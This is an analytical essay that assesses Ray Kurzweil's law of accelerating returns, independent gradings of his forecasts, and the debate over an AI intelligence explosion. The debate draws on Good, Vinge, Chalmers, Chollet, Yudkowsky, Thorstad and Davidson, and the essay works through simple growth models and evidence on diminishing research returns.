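The inventor Ray Kurzweil bases his forecast on technology instead of population, so falling birth rates do not refute it. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has repeatedly claimed that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". He says that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines, an event he calls the Singularity. Both dates rest on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which combines a well-measured trend, the falling price of computing, with a much bolder claim about evolution as a whole.

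### From S-curves to an exponential

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, objects that most people expect change to continue at today's pace. He thinks the pace doubles every decade and that the doubling time is shrinking, so the twenty-first century should bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. A fixed ten-year doubling would give about 14,800 years. Nobody can check either figure, because progress as a whole has no unit of measurement, just as Teilhard had none for complexity.

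Kurzweil attributes accelerating returns to feedback. Each stage of evolution produces better methods, which speed up the next stage, as when engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. Any single technology follows an S-curve and eventually levels off. He argues that another technology then takes over, as transistors did when engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes, and that the successive S-curves together form an exponential.

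Successive technologies produce exponential growth only under certain conditions. Suppose a new technology arrives every ten years. If the performance ceilings are 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, total growth is roughly exponential. If they are 10, 20, 30 and 40, growth is roughly linear, and if no successor arrives, it stops. After jets replaced propellers, the official speed record for jet aircraft rose to about 3,500 kilometres an hour in 1976 and has not been broken since.

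Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, says that as a technology approaches its limits, research pressure builds to find the next one. This pressure explains why people look for a successor, but not why they find one in time. He also says that the law covers only information technologies, because storing or moving a bit takes hardly any material, though in 2001 he had applied it to "all of technology". The narrower version is easier to defend, but its boundary is vague. Kurzweil says that shavers are "not (yet)" an information technology, while medicine became one when scientists read the genome.

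He also offers a small mathematical model. Let *W* be the world's knowledge of how to build computers and *V* the computing power that a fixed sum buys. He assumes

*V* = *c*₁*W* and d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*V*

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are constants. Knowledge then grows in proportion to itself, which is exponential growth. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the growth rate rises too, and the result is what Kurzweil calls double exponential growth. (The solution in his essay has *t*² in the exponent, which is slower than a double exponential, but the curve he fits to the data is a real one.)

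The model depends on the assumption that a given amount of computing always adds the same amount of knowledge. If each advance needed computing in proportion to what people already knew, the second equation would become d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*V*/*W*, and knowledge would grow linearly. Both versions contain the feedback loop, so the loop alone does not determine which kind of growth will follow.

### What the price of computing shows

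Kurzweil bases the measured part of the law on a chart of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century, which shows how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy. The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical devices, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only integrated circuits. According to Kurzweil, price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

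This is good evidence that one exponential trend can outlast several technologies. Kurzweil points out that neither the world wars nor the Great Depression disturbed it. But the trend depends on physics, manufacturing and demand, and its persistence through those events does not show that it would continue after the end of cheap miniaturisation.

Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity at 20 quadrillion (2 × 10¹⁶) calculations per second and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power in about 2023. Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card went on sale in January 2025 for $2,000, or slightly more than $1,000 in year-2000 dollars. It performs about 0.1 quadrillion calculations per second at standard precision, roughly 1/200 of Kurzweil's figure. By Nvidia's most favourable count, which uses very low-precision numbers, it performs 3.4 quadrillion, about a sixth of his figure. The second comparison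 is fairer, since Kurzweil assumed that brain-like calculations would need less precision.

Kurzweil's formula implied that the doubling time would be under a year by now. Researchers at Epoch AI examined 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021 and found a doubling time of about two and a half years. So computing has kept getting cheaper exponentially, but the acceleration that gives the law its name has not continued. The programmer Dan Luu recalls that when Kurzweil was writing, even undergraduate courses taught that the unusually fast gains could not last. Luu thinks Kurzweil went wrong by studying the shape of the curve instead of the engineering that produced it.

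Even if Kurzweil's exponential curve is right, his date for the Singularity depends on how much machine intelligence he counts as a break in history. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he chose 2045 because he calculated that the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence at the time he wrote. If that power doubles every year, a threshold of a million times would move the date to about 2035, and a threshold of a trillion times would move it to about 2055.

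### The chart that starts at the Big Bang

To extend the law beyond computers, Kurzweil plotted milestones in the history of the universe, life and technology. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each milestone happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step along them multiplies the number of years by ten. The points fall close to a straight line running down towards the present, which seems to show that important events have been arriving faster and faster for billions of years.

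A chooser who remembers recent events better can produce the same line. Imagine an island where people have made one invention every ten years for 6,400 years, all equally important. A chronicler who wants a short list picks these:

| Invention chosen (years ago) | Years until the next one chosen |
|---|---|
| 6,400 | 3,200 |
| 3,200 | 1,600 |
| 1,600 | 800 |
| 800 | 400 |
| 400 | 200 |
| 200 | 100 |
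| 100 | 50 |

Her last choice is the invention of 50 years ago. Each gap is half the invention's age, so the points form a straight line on Kurzweil's axes, although the rate of invention never changed. She could have made the same list even if the islanders had slowed to one invention every 25 years over the last four centuries. The line appears because she chooses more events close to her own time.

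A chronicler with the same habit 3,000 years earlier would have drawn a line leading to her own day. The technology writer Kevin Kelly made this point about Kurzweil's chart in 2006, writing that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn it in 1800, it would have suggested that the singularity was happening then.

Kurzweil's defence is that fifteen lists from different sources agree. But the people who compiled them all lived at about the same time, so the lists could share the same bias. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis, who collected the data, says in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that the lists are also less independent than Kurzweil suggests. Modis published fourteen of them himself. One consisted of his own guesses, and another came to him without dates, which he supplied. Both drew heavily on the other twelve, one of which came from a biology professor's class assignment on the internet.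 Kurzweil's fifteenth list was an average of thirteen of the others.

The chart also has the wrong shape for Kurzweil's law. If each gap is the same share of the time left before the present, growth is hyperbolic, like von Foerster's. Under exponential growth, the gaps would halve every fixed number of years, forming a steep curve on these axes instead of a straight line. The sociologist Andrey Korotayev refitted Modis's milestones in 2018 and found a hyperbola with a singularity in 2029. He took this as a sign that the acceleration would soon slow down.

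Technological change has certainly sped up over the long run. People and their ancestors made much the same kind of stone hand axe for more than a million years, and bias in choosing events does not explain that. But the chart cannot measure how fast change has accelerated or show that the acceleration will continue. No known mechanism makes the formation of galaxies and the design of microchips parts of one process.

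### Modis's S-curve

Modis reads the milestones differently because, he argues, nothing in nature follows an exponential forever, and every real growth process is part of an S-curve, even if only the early part is visible. He also doubts that Kurzweil's close fits prove much. Kurzweil displays a correlation statistic, R², beside his curves as a mark of quality, but predictions of 10, 20 and 30 correlate perfectly with measurements of 1, 2 and 3 even though they are ten times too high.

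Modis's main argument concerns the "knee", the point at which an exponential seems to turn sharply upwards. Kurzweil wrote that many technologies were near this point. Modis replies that an exponential has no knee, because it grows at a constant percentage rate and the apparent bend moves with the chart's scale. An S-curve does have fixed reference points. Modis judged that growth in world population, American oil production and transistors on chips had begun to look explosive at between 3 and 28 per cent of the eventual ceiling.

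Modis concluded that less than a hundredfold growth remains after the knee of the curve. In Kurzweil's charts, computing power reaches 6 × 10²³ calculations per second in 2045, so Modis expected a ceiling of about 10²⁵, whereas Kurzweil expected 10⁵⁰ or more. Modis's later chapter *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* lowered the estimate of remaining growth to about a factor of ten.

This argument relies on the knee, which Modis had just said was a matter of perception. For world population, he could place it at 8 or 28 per cent of the ceiling, depending on whether the population explosion began in the seventeenth century or after the Second World War. He also has to assume that Kurzweil is right to place the knee in the present, because otherwise the rule gives no ceiling for computing.

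Kurzweil had already answered the general objection in 2001. He agreed that each technology follows an S-curve and that computing as a whole must eventually reach physical limits, but he thought these limits were too distant to matter this century. By 2010 he was predicting that computing would reach them late in the century, still well after 2045. The two men therefore agree that growth must level off but disagree about when, and only evidence about the physics and cost of computing can settle that.

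Modis's own ceilings have often been too low. In 2006 he expected the number of transistors on a chip to grow at most about thirtyfold. The largest processors then had about 1.7 billion, and Nvidia's H100 of 2022 has 80 billion, 47 times as many. He was right that growth would slow, since the number doubled about every three years instead of every two.

In 2005 Modis forecast that internet use would level off near 72 per cent. If that is a share of all Americans, it was about 20 points too low, since roughly 92 per cent were online by the early 2020s (about 95 per cent of adults). Smartphones, which brought the internet to people without a home computer, probably explain part of the error. If so, he missed the kind of change Kurzweil's theory describes, in which a new technology takes over as an old one levels off.

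Modis updates his milestone forecasts in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* and claims some success. An exponential trend implied new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and he has seen none. His S-curve predicts the next one in about 2033, perhaps a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. But his claim depends on what counts as a milestone, and the theory gives no way to decide. A supporter of Kurzweil could count the smartphone and the rise of deep learning, the method behind current AI.

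### A theory of history or of computing?

The economist Graeme Snooks accuses Kurzweil of historicism, objecting that Kurzweil extends a historical pattern into the future without a scientific theory of what drives it. In 1996 Snooks had himself described an accelerating series of revolutions in life and technology, so he objects to Kurzweil's reasoning more than to the pattern. His charge fits the milestone chart well but is too strong for the price of computing. Kurzweil does name a mechanism for that trend, though his model leaves out most of what could stop it.

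Economic growth is another test of the law, since a doubling of progress every decade should show up in output. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* compares Kurzweil's expectations with American growth from 2002 to 2024 and finds no lasting increase in the growth rate. Growth exceeded 3.5 per cent only in 2004, as the housing bubble began, and in 2021, as the economy recovered from the pandemic. Kurzweil acknowledged a "productivity puzzle" in his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*.

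The official figures probably miss some of the value of free services such as search engines and online maps, but the missing value would have to be large, and grow every year, to hide a doubling of progress every decade. Another possible explanation is that computing is still too small a part of the economy for its growth to dominate. Nordhaus tests this possibility.

The economist John Quiggin reviewed *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005 and reposted his review in October 2026 as "The Singularity has been postponed". The growth figures support that title for Kurzweil's interim predictions. They are weaker evidence about 2045, because they end before most of the recent spending on AI and because a forecaster who expects a late explosion can accept slow growth now. But accepting slow growth now means giving up the claim that the acceleration is already visible across society.

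### How many forecasts came true

Kurzweil has published hundreds of dated forecasts, many more than most futurists. The best known come from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which describes the world of 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In 2010 he graded his 147 forecasts for 2009, judging 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. His admirers quote a success rate of 86 per cent, which counts the first two groups as correct.

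He graded his forecasts generously. He counted as true the forecast that people would commonly have computers embedded in their clothing and jewellery, partly because people carried phones in their pockets and pinned music players to their shirts. He also defended the forecast that three-dimensional chips would be in common use, though the analysts he quoted expected one leading type to make up 6 per cent of the chip market by 2015. His argument about translating telephones is better. Nobody sold one in June 2009, but phone apps that translated speech were popular by December.

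In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong divided the same forecasts into 172 statements, which nine volunteers graded on a five-point scale from "true" to "false", with "cannot decide" in the middle. A separate group from Youtopia, a website for volunteers, graded more harshly. Armstrong later organised an exercise in which 34 people graded 105 statements from the predictions for 2019. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the results. The table counts "weakly true" as true and "weakly false" as false.

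| Graders | Forecasts | True | Undecided or partly true | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia group | 172 for 2009 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Armstrong's second group | 105 for 2019 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster "with very poor self-assessment". He argued that many of the statements were specific enough that 30 per cent was well above chance, but nobody has worked out what chance would be. Graders of the 2019 forecasts gave their highest accuracy rating to the statement that a human underclass would still be an issue. Kurzweil also predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. A grader who marked the first false and the second true gave him one success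 out of two, even though the bolder prediction had failed.

Luu rejects the way Armstrong combined the volunteers' grades. Armstrong's percentages are shares of all the grades given. Because volunteers could skip predictions, those who graded more had more influence, and predictions with more grades counted more. Luu counts only about three grades per prediction in the 2009 set. Armstrong had already checked the effect of the volunteers' unequal influence by giving each of the nine equal weight, and the result hardly changed.

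For the 2019 set, Luu suggests averaging the grades for each statement, on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false). Only 3 of the 105 averages round to "true", while 32 are at least 4.5 and round to "false". An average near either end requires almost all graders to agree, so most statements fall in the middle. But both ends are equally hard to reach, so the imbalance still counts against Kurzweil.

In 2022 Luu published his own grading of Kurzweil's forecasts and judged 4 of 59 correct, or 7 per cent. Counting three borderline cases as correct would make it 7 of 62. He graded a list on Wikipedia that one of Kurzweil's associates had cited as evidence of Kurzweil's accuracy. Kurzweil's 86 per cent came from a different set, so the two figures do not directly contradict each other. Luu worked alone, read each statement literally and gave no credit for near misses. *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions*,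 a reply to his article, objects to this way of judging track records.

A strict reading is reasonable for someone who wants to rely on a date, but it treats a prediction that came true three years late the same as one that never came true. Luu's more damaging finding is that the successful forecasts were mostly cautious, such as continued economic growth and wide use of cochlear implants, and did not need a law of accelerating returns.

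Much of the disagreement over Kurzweil's accuracy comes from the vague wording of his predictions. "Common," for example, can mean that a product is on sale somewhere or that most people own one, and Kurzweil usually chose the meaning that made him right. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* examines his prediction that computers would disappear by 2010. The prediction was false if read literally, and hardly worth making if it meant only that digital devices would become smaller and more popular. His accuracy was far below his own figure in all the independent gradings.

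### 2029 and the forecasts that lag

Some readers of Armstrong's results suggested that Kurzweil describes the right future but dates it too early. If he is usually ten years early, human-level AI would arrive in about 2039. If change takes twice as long as he expects, the thirty years from 1999 to 2029 would become sixty, moving the date to 2059. Neither rule has been tested properly, and a single average may hide differences between fields. A commenter on Armstrong's first assessment observed that Kurzweil did much better on software than on hardware and biology. In the 2019 exercise, all five statements that every grader called false came from his descriptions of virtual reality, such as artificial touch that users could not tell from the real thing.

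His forecast for AI has proved more accurate. In 2001 he expected computers to read and understand text on their own by the second decade of the century, and then to read all the world's literature. The language models of the 2020s learned in roughly this way, by training on enormous amounts of text. But the route he considered "most compelling" was copying the design of the human brain, which is not how current systems were developed. So if human-level AI arrives in 2029, he will have been right that cheap computing was important but largely wrong about how people would use it.

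In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet Kurzweil $20,000 that by 2029 no machine would pass the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person through typed conversation. In a study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025), people who chatted for five minutes with a human and with the language model GPT-4.5 identified the model as the human 73 per cent of the time. The bet requires two-hour interviews, which are much harder to pass, but Kurzweil now has a realistic chance of winning. Even if he wins, a machine that can pass for a person in conversation cannot necessarily do everything a person can.

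That broader claim is still unproven in late 2026. AI systems can do long programming tasks and advanced mathematics, but they are unreliable at some kinds of work, and robots cannot replace a plumber or a nurse. Forecasters disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, partly because they define it differently. The 2029 date seemed eccentric to many researchers in 1999 and no longer does, but three years is a short time to close all the remaining gaps.

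Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast in July 2026 that people were now "in the singularity". The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) argues that they are not, because AI cannot yet learn as it goes or make itself smarter. AI companies do already use their models to help build new ones, but people still direct that work. The merger with machines that Kurzweil forecasts for 2045 has hardly started.

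Kurzweil's forecasts for nanotechnology are the furthest behind schedule. He expected robots the size of blood cells to be practical by 2030, with billions travelling through a person's capillaries to scan the brain from inside. Nothing close to this exists. He also expected lattices of carbon nanotubes to be a common form of computer circuit by 2019, but manufacturers still make nearly all chips from silicon.

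Kurzweil made a similar mistake about the speed of medical progress. In 1999 he predicted a life expectancy of over 100 by 2019 and about 120 by 2029. In 2001 he wrote that within a decade medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year, and he put the current gain at "almost a half a year". Luu points out that the actual gain was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. Much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries preventing early deaths, which is little evidence of how far the maximum human lifespan can be extended. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date for gaining more than a year per year to 2029.

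The measurements behind Kurzweil's optimism about medicine were partly right. Reading a human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and now costs a few hundred dollars, a steeper fall than in the cost of computing. But researchers still have to find out what the genes do, develop a treatment and follow patients for years to see whether it works. The cost of developing a new drug has also risen. American life expectancy was 76.8 years in 2000 and 79.0 in 2024, a gain of about five weeks a year.

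## The intelligence explosion argument and its critics

The argument for an intelligence explosion rests on machines designing better machines, not on a growth curve, so an explosion could still happen even if Kurzweil is wrong about every date. Critics therefore have to dispute the reasoning, and most dispute how much each improvement would help with the next.

### Good's four steps

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, set out the argument in a few lines:

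1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

He concluded that this machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

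The first step is a definition and the second is hard to deny, but the third has a gap. Good compared the machine with any one person, but nobody designs a computer chip alone. A machine could outthink each of a chipmaker's engineers and still be worse at designing chips than the company, which has thousands of engineers as well as laboratories and factories. Good's conclusion requires enough copies of the machine, running cheaply enough, to replace the whole company.

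The fourth step is a bigger leap, because a machine that can design a better one may improve on itself only slightly. Suppose the first machine's successor is 10 per cent more intelligent, the next gains 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent, and so on. The total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent, however many generations follow. If every generation gains 10 per cent instead, intelligence increases a hundredfold in 49 generations. Good's reasoning is consistent with both cases, so his word "unquestionably" was too strong.

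Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century. He believed its designers would first have to understand more about the human brain or human thought, and most of his paper is about how groups of brain cells might store meanings and memories. The century ended without such a machine, so his estimate of the timing was wrong, but nobody has yet been able to test his claim about what would happen afterwards.

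### Vinge's dates

Vinge quoted Good's argument in 1993 and added an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt to problems mostly at the speed of natural selection, which works by trial and error in the world itself. People can imagine the results of their actions, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected an equally large change from machines that run such simulations at much higher speeds.

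Vernor Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He kept both dates in notes for a 2010 talk, and 2030 is still four years away.

Vinge got his dates largely from the trend in computer hardware rather than from the argument itself. He also reported that experts disagreed widely about how far hardware was from matching the brain. At a 1992 workshop, most participants thought it would do so in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032, which is close to Vinge's own range. But some put the largest computers of the day within a factor of a thousand of the brain, while others thought they might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, a thousandfold gap closes in about 2012 and a ten-billionfold gap in about 2058. Vinge accepted that if the second group was right, there might never be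 a singularity.

He also doubted that speed alone would be enough, because a dog's mind running very fast might live through a thousand years without reaching any human insight.

### Conditions and inevitability

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restated Good's argument so that opponents could see exactly which step they had to reject. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI before long, that AI+ will follow soon after AI, and that AI++ will follow soon after AI+. His time limits are generous, since "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades.

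Chalmers supports the first premise by pointing out that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so people, who can plan, should eventually produce it too. For the second, he argues that engineers can usually improve on a method that works. Some methods are exceptions. Having children produces human-level intelligence, for example, but doing it more skilfully does not produce exceptional intelligence. Engineers can improve a program that learns, however, by giving it a better learning procedure or more data, and companies have improved AI systems this way since he wrote.

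Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", by which Chalmers means disasters, a lack of interest in building such machines, and deliberate prevention. This clause could make the argument impossible to refute, as the counteracting influences did for Marx's law of the falling rate of profit. Chalmers guards against this by not counting everything that might stop a singularity as a defeater. He would be wrong if AI+ systems existed, they and their owners wanted better ones, and circumstances were favourable, but AI++ never appeared. He admits it is less clear whether a shortage of resources is a defeater or a sign that the machines never had the ability.

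Popper's charge of historicism does not apply to an argument whose mechanism and conditions are stated in this way. Vinge's version is more vulnerable to the charge because he called the singularity an "inevitable consequence" of people's natural competitiveness and the possibilities of technology. He softened this slightly by comparing the singularity to an avalanche, which a small push can start in a better or worse way.

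Chalmers thought the most likely reason for an explosion not to happen was active prevention or a lack of motivation. When he discussed prevention at the US military academy at West Point, cadets and staff agreed that their government would not attempt it, because a foreign power would then be more likely to produce an explosion first. This is Vinge's argument from competition again. Its truth depends on politics, so computer science alone could not show that the explosion is inevitable.

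### How strong the feedback has to be

A simple equation separates the possible outcomes. Let *I* be the intelligence of the best machines on some scale, and suppose that it grows at the rate

d*I*/d*t* = *cI*^*r*

The constant *c* sets the initial speed, and *r* describes how strongly intelligence feeds back into its own growth. If *r* is 1, growth is exponential, and if *r* is greater than 1, it is hyperbolic. If *r* is less than 1, the percentage growth rate falls as the machines improve. The table starts with *I* = 1 and uses a *c* of 0.1 a year, so *I* initially grows by 10 per cent a year in every column.

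| Year | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |

The three columns follow (1 + 0.05*t*)², e^(0.1*t*) and 1 / (1 − 0.05*t*)². After two years they differ by only 2 per cent, so early growth is almost no use for estimating *r*. As with von Foerster's formula, the infinite value cannot describe anything real, so the important question is how far intelligence gets before the equation fails.

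Raising *r* slightly above the threshold of 1 also makes little difference at first. With an *r* of 1.1, intelligence grows 9.3-fold in twenty years, compared with 7.4-fold with an *r* of 1, and it reaches infinity only after a century. Exponential growth can also be slow, as a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) illustrates with a savings account that pays 1 per cent interest.

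The "speed explosion", which Chalmers takes from the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff and an early essay by Yudkowsky, makes it easier to see what determines *r*. Suppose human-level machines need two years of work to double the speed of computers. The machines then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the one after that takes three months. All later doublings also happen within four years of the start. This is the growth equation with an *r* of 2.

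The calculation assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. If each one takes twice as much work as the last, the extra work cancels the extra speed, and a doubling takes two years every time. If each takes three times as much, the intervals grow from 2 years to 3 and then 4.5, and progress slows. Acceleration therefore depends on whether the machines' ability to do research grows faster than the difficulty of the research. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky calls this the question of "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and identifies it as the key issue.

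Chalmers acknowledges that for any scale of intelligence on which his argument works, there is almost certainly another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. Exponential growth looks like a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so claims that progress is "linear" or "exponential" mean little until someone says what the scale measures.

### Chollet's brain in a jar

François Chollet, the software engineer who created Keras, a popular tool for building neural networks, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Yudkowsky responded almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded.

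Chollet argued mainly that intelligence is part of a larger system of body, environment and culture. He doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days, and he noted that children who grow up without human company never fully acquire language. In his view, improving the brain alone cannot make a mind arbitrarily intelligent, just as speeding up the conveyor belt alone cannot raise a factory's output.

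He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats chance on average across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that most of those problems come from worlds without any patterns, unlike the actual one. He gave the example of an old rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule gives the next toss a probability of (*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2) of coming up heads, which is 5/6 after four heads in a row. The rule is useless if every sequence of tosses is equally likely, but it works well wherever biased coins stay biased. A method can be general enough for the actual world without working in every conceivable one, so the theorem sets no useful limit on machines.

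The rest of Chollet's point comes down to how much experience of its environment a mind needs. Any mind needs some, but Yudkowsky objected that it may not need much. His example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and became far better than any human player in three days. The example is less helpful for research in general. A computer can play millions of games of Go in three days, and the rules determine the winner of each one at once. Researchers, by contrast, usually have to make and test a new material to learn whether it is strong, and try a new way of training AI to learn whether it works.

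Chollet also argued that if intelligence were what mattered, people with exceptionally high IQs would be taking over the world. Yudkowsky answered that all human brains share nearly the same design, so the differences between people tell us little about what other designs could do. Even the cleverest chimpanzee has never built a rocket, but that doesn't show that humans can't. This is a good answer to the claim that an intelligence explosion is impossible, but it gives no reason to think one is more likely.

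Chollet's best argument addresses the gap in Good's third step. He wrote that no individual could build a human-level AI, because that takes a whole civilisation with its books, tools and institutions, and that a single AI could not build one more intelligent than itself either. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, similarly distinguish intelligence, an individual's mental capacity, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems with the help of tools and other artefacts. Human intelligence has changed little while techne has grown enormously.

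Yudkowsky replied that civilisations use their brains inefficiently. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat an internet team of thousands of players led by four chess masters. A machine that thinks faster and works directly with its own software might not need a civilisation's worth of minds. But a million copies of an AI could also coordinate badly, as the chess team did. Yudkowsky's reply is stronger now because language models train on a large part of what civilisation has written down, so they start with much of its knowledge, though not with its factories and laboratories.

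Finally, Chollet argued that feedback loops are common and do not lead to explosive growth. Science improves the tools of science, yet he thought physics had advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. He concluded that real self-improving systems progress linearly or along an S-curve. Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent science had not accelerated, which he blamed on bureaucracy, but pointed out that the world economy has grown exponentially. His example refutes the claim that no complex system can grow exponentially, but it does not show that a loop can keep accelerating on its own, because the number of workers and researchers was rising too.

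### When ideas become harder to find

The philosopher David Thorstad grants that machines may approach human intelligence but disputes what singularity writers expect to happen next. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he points out how fast intelligence would have to grow. At 2 per cent a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. If intelligence doubled every two years, the same increase would take 20 years. In a model by Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad argues that claims of such rapid growth need very strong evidence and that their defenders have not supplied it.

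Thorstad expects slower growth mainly for the reason Alexander gave, that the easier discoveries come first. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the remaining fish are the hardest to catch. For every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Thorstad says that replacing human researchers with machines would not change this, because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves.

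The best-known measurements come from "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. As Thorstad reports, they found that the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept pace with Moore's law only because the industry did about eighteen times as much research.

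The speed example suggests that an eighteen-fold fall need not prevent an explosion. Moore's law produced about 21 doublings in those 43 years, so each doubling took about 14 per cent more work than the one before. A loop keeps accelerating as long as that increase is below 100 per cent. At 14 per cent, the doublings would take 2 years, then 1.14, then 0.65, and all of them would fit into 4.7 years instead of 4. The calculation is unrealistic because faster chips do not speed up every part of chip research, but it shows that research can become steadily harder without stopping an explosion.

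Other fields are much less favourable. For the American economy as a whole, the four economists' estimate implies that each doubling of productivity takes eight or nine times as much research as the last. At that rate, each step in the speed example would take more than four times as long as the one before. Whether AI research is more like chips or the wider economy in this respect matters more than the fact that its productivity falls.

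Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear growth in performance. Neil Thompson and colleagues found this pattern in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil. If intelligence grew in proportion to the number of transistors on a chip, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, which Thorstad reasonably doubts.

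However, the chess and Go results depend on the choice of scale. Elo points measure players' strength, and every 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten. If a program gains 400 points each decade, its Elo rating grows linearly while its odds of winning grow exponentially. Thorstad invites his opponents to produce a measure that grows exponentially, and the odds of winning are one, although nobody knows whether they measure intelligence better than Elo points do.

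Chalmers called diminishing returns perhaps the most serious of the structural obstacles to an explosion. He answered that small differences in ability can have large effects, since Alan Turing designed a computer while an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries remained. He adds that Turing was exceptional at design, and that many equally intelligent people could not have done what he did. Both criticisms are fair, but Chalmers only needs returns to stay high long enough to reach superintelligence, and Thorstad's evidence does not show that they would fall before then.

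Researchers have since tried to estimate the strength of the feedback for AI software alone, which could improve without new chips. In a 2025 paper for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden defined *r* slightly differently, as the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once, with the same threshold at 1. Their estimates ran from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. Because this range includes both feedback that fades and feedback that accelerates, the estimates support taking an explosion seriously but not expecting one with confidence. They also rely on data from years when the number of researchers and the amount of computing power grew together, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed.

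A loop that fades could still bring rapid change. *Unbundling the intelligence explosion* describes a calculation with an *r* of 0.7 in which AI takes over all AI research and makes 3.5 years' worth of progress in the first year without extra computing power. A huge new workforce can find many improvements quickly even if each one takes longer than the last. In an earlier report, which *The AI explosion might never happen* summarises, Davidson estimated how long AI might take to go from being able to automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. His median was 2.9 years, with an 80 per cent chance that the figure lies between 0.8 and 12.5 years.

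### Slow steps and scarce machines

Even if good ideas remain plentiful, some parts of research may not speed up. Thorstad borrows an argument from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Like Bengoetxea, he points to the mines, factories and power that better hardware needs, and finds it implausible that they could all become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

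Yudkowsky accepts that such limits exist. He guessed that if AI researchers' brains ran a thousand times faster, with no new experiments in physics or biology, progress might speed up only fifty-fold, which implies that about 2 per cent of the work would not speed up. The disagreement is partly about this percentage. If half the work cannot be accelerated, progress can at most double. If the share is a tenth, up to ten years of progress could happen in one, which most people would regard as an upheaval. A bottleneck also slows the process without necessarily limiting how far it can eventually go.

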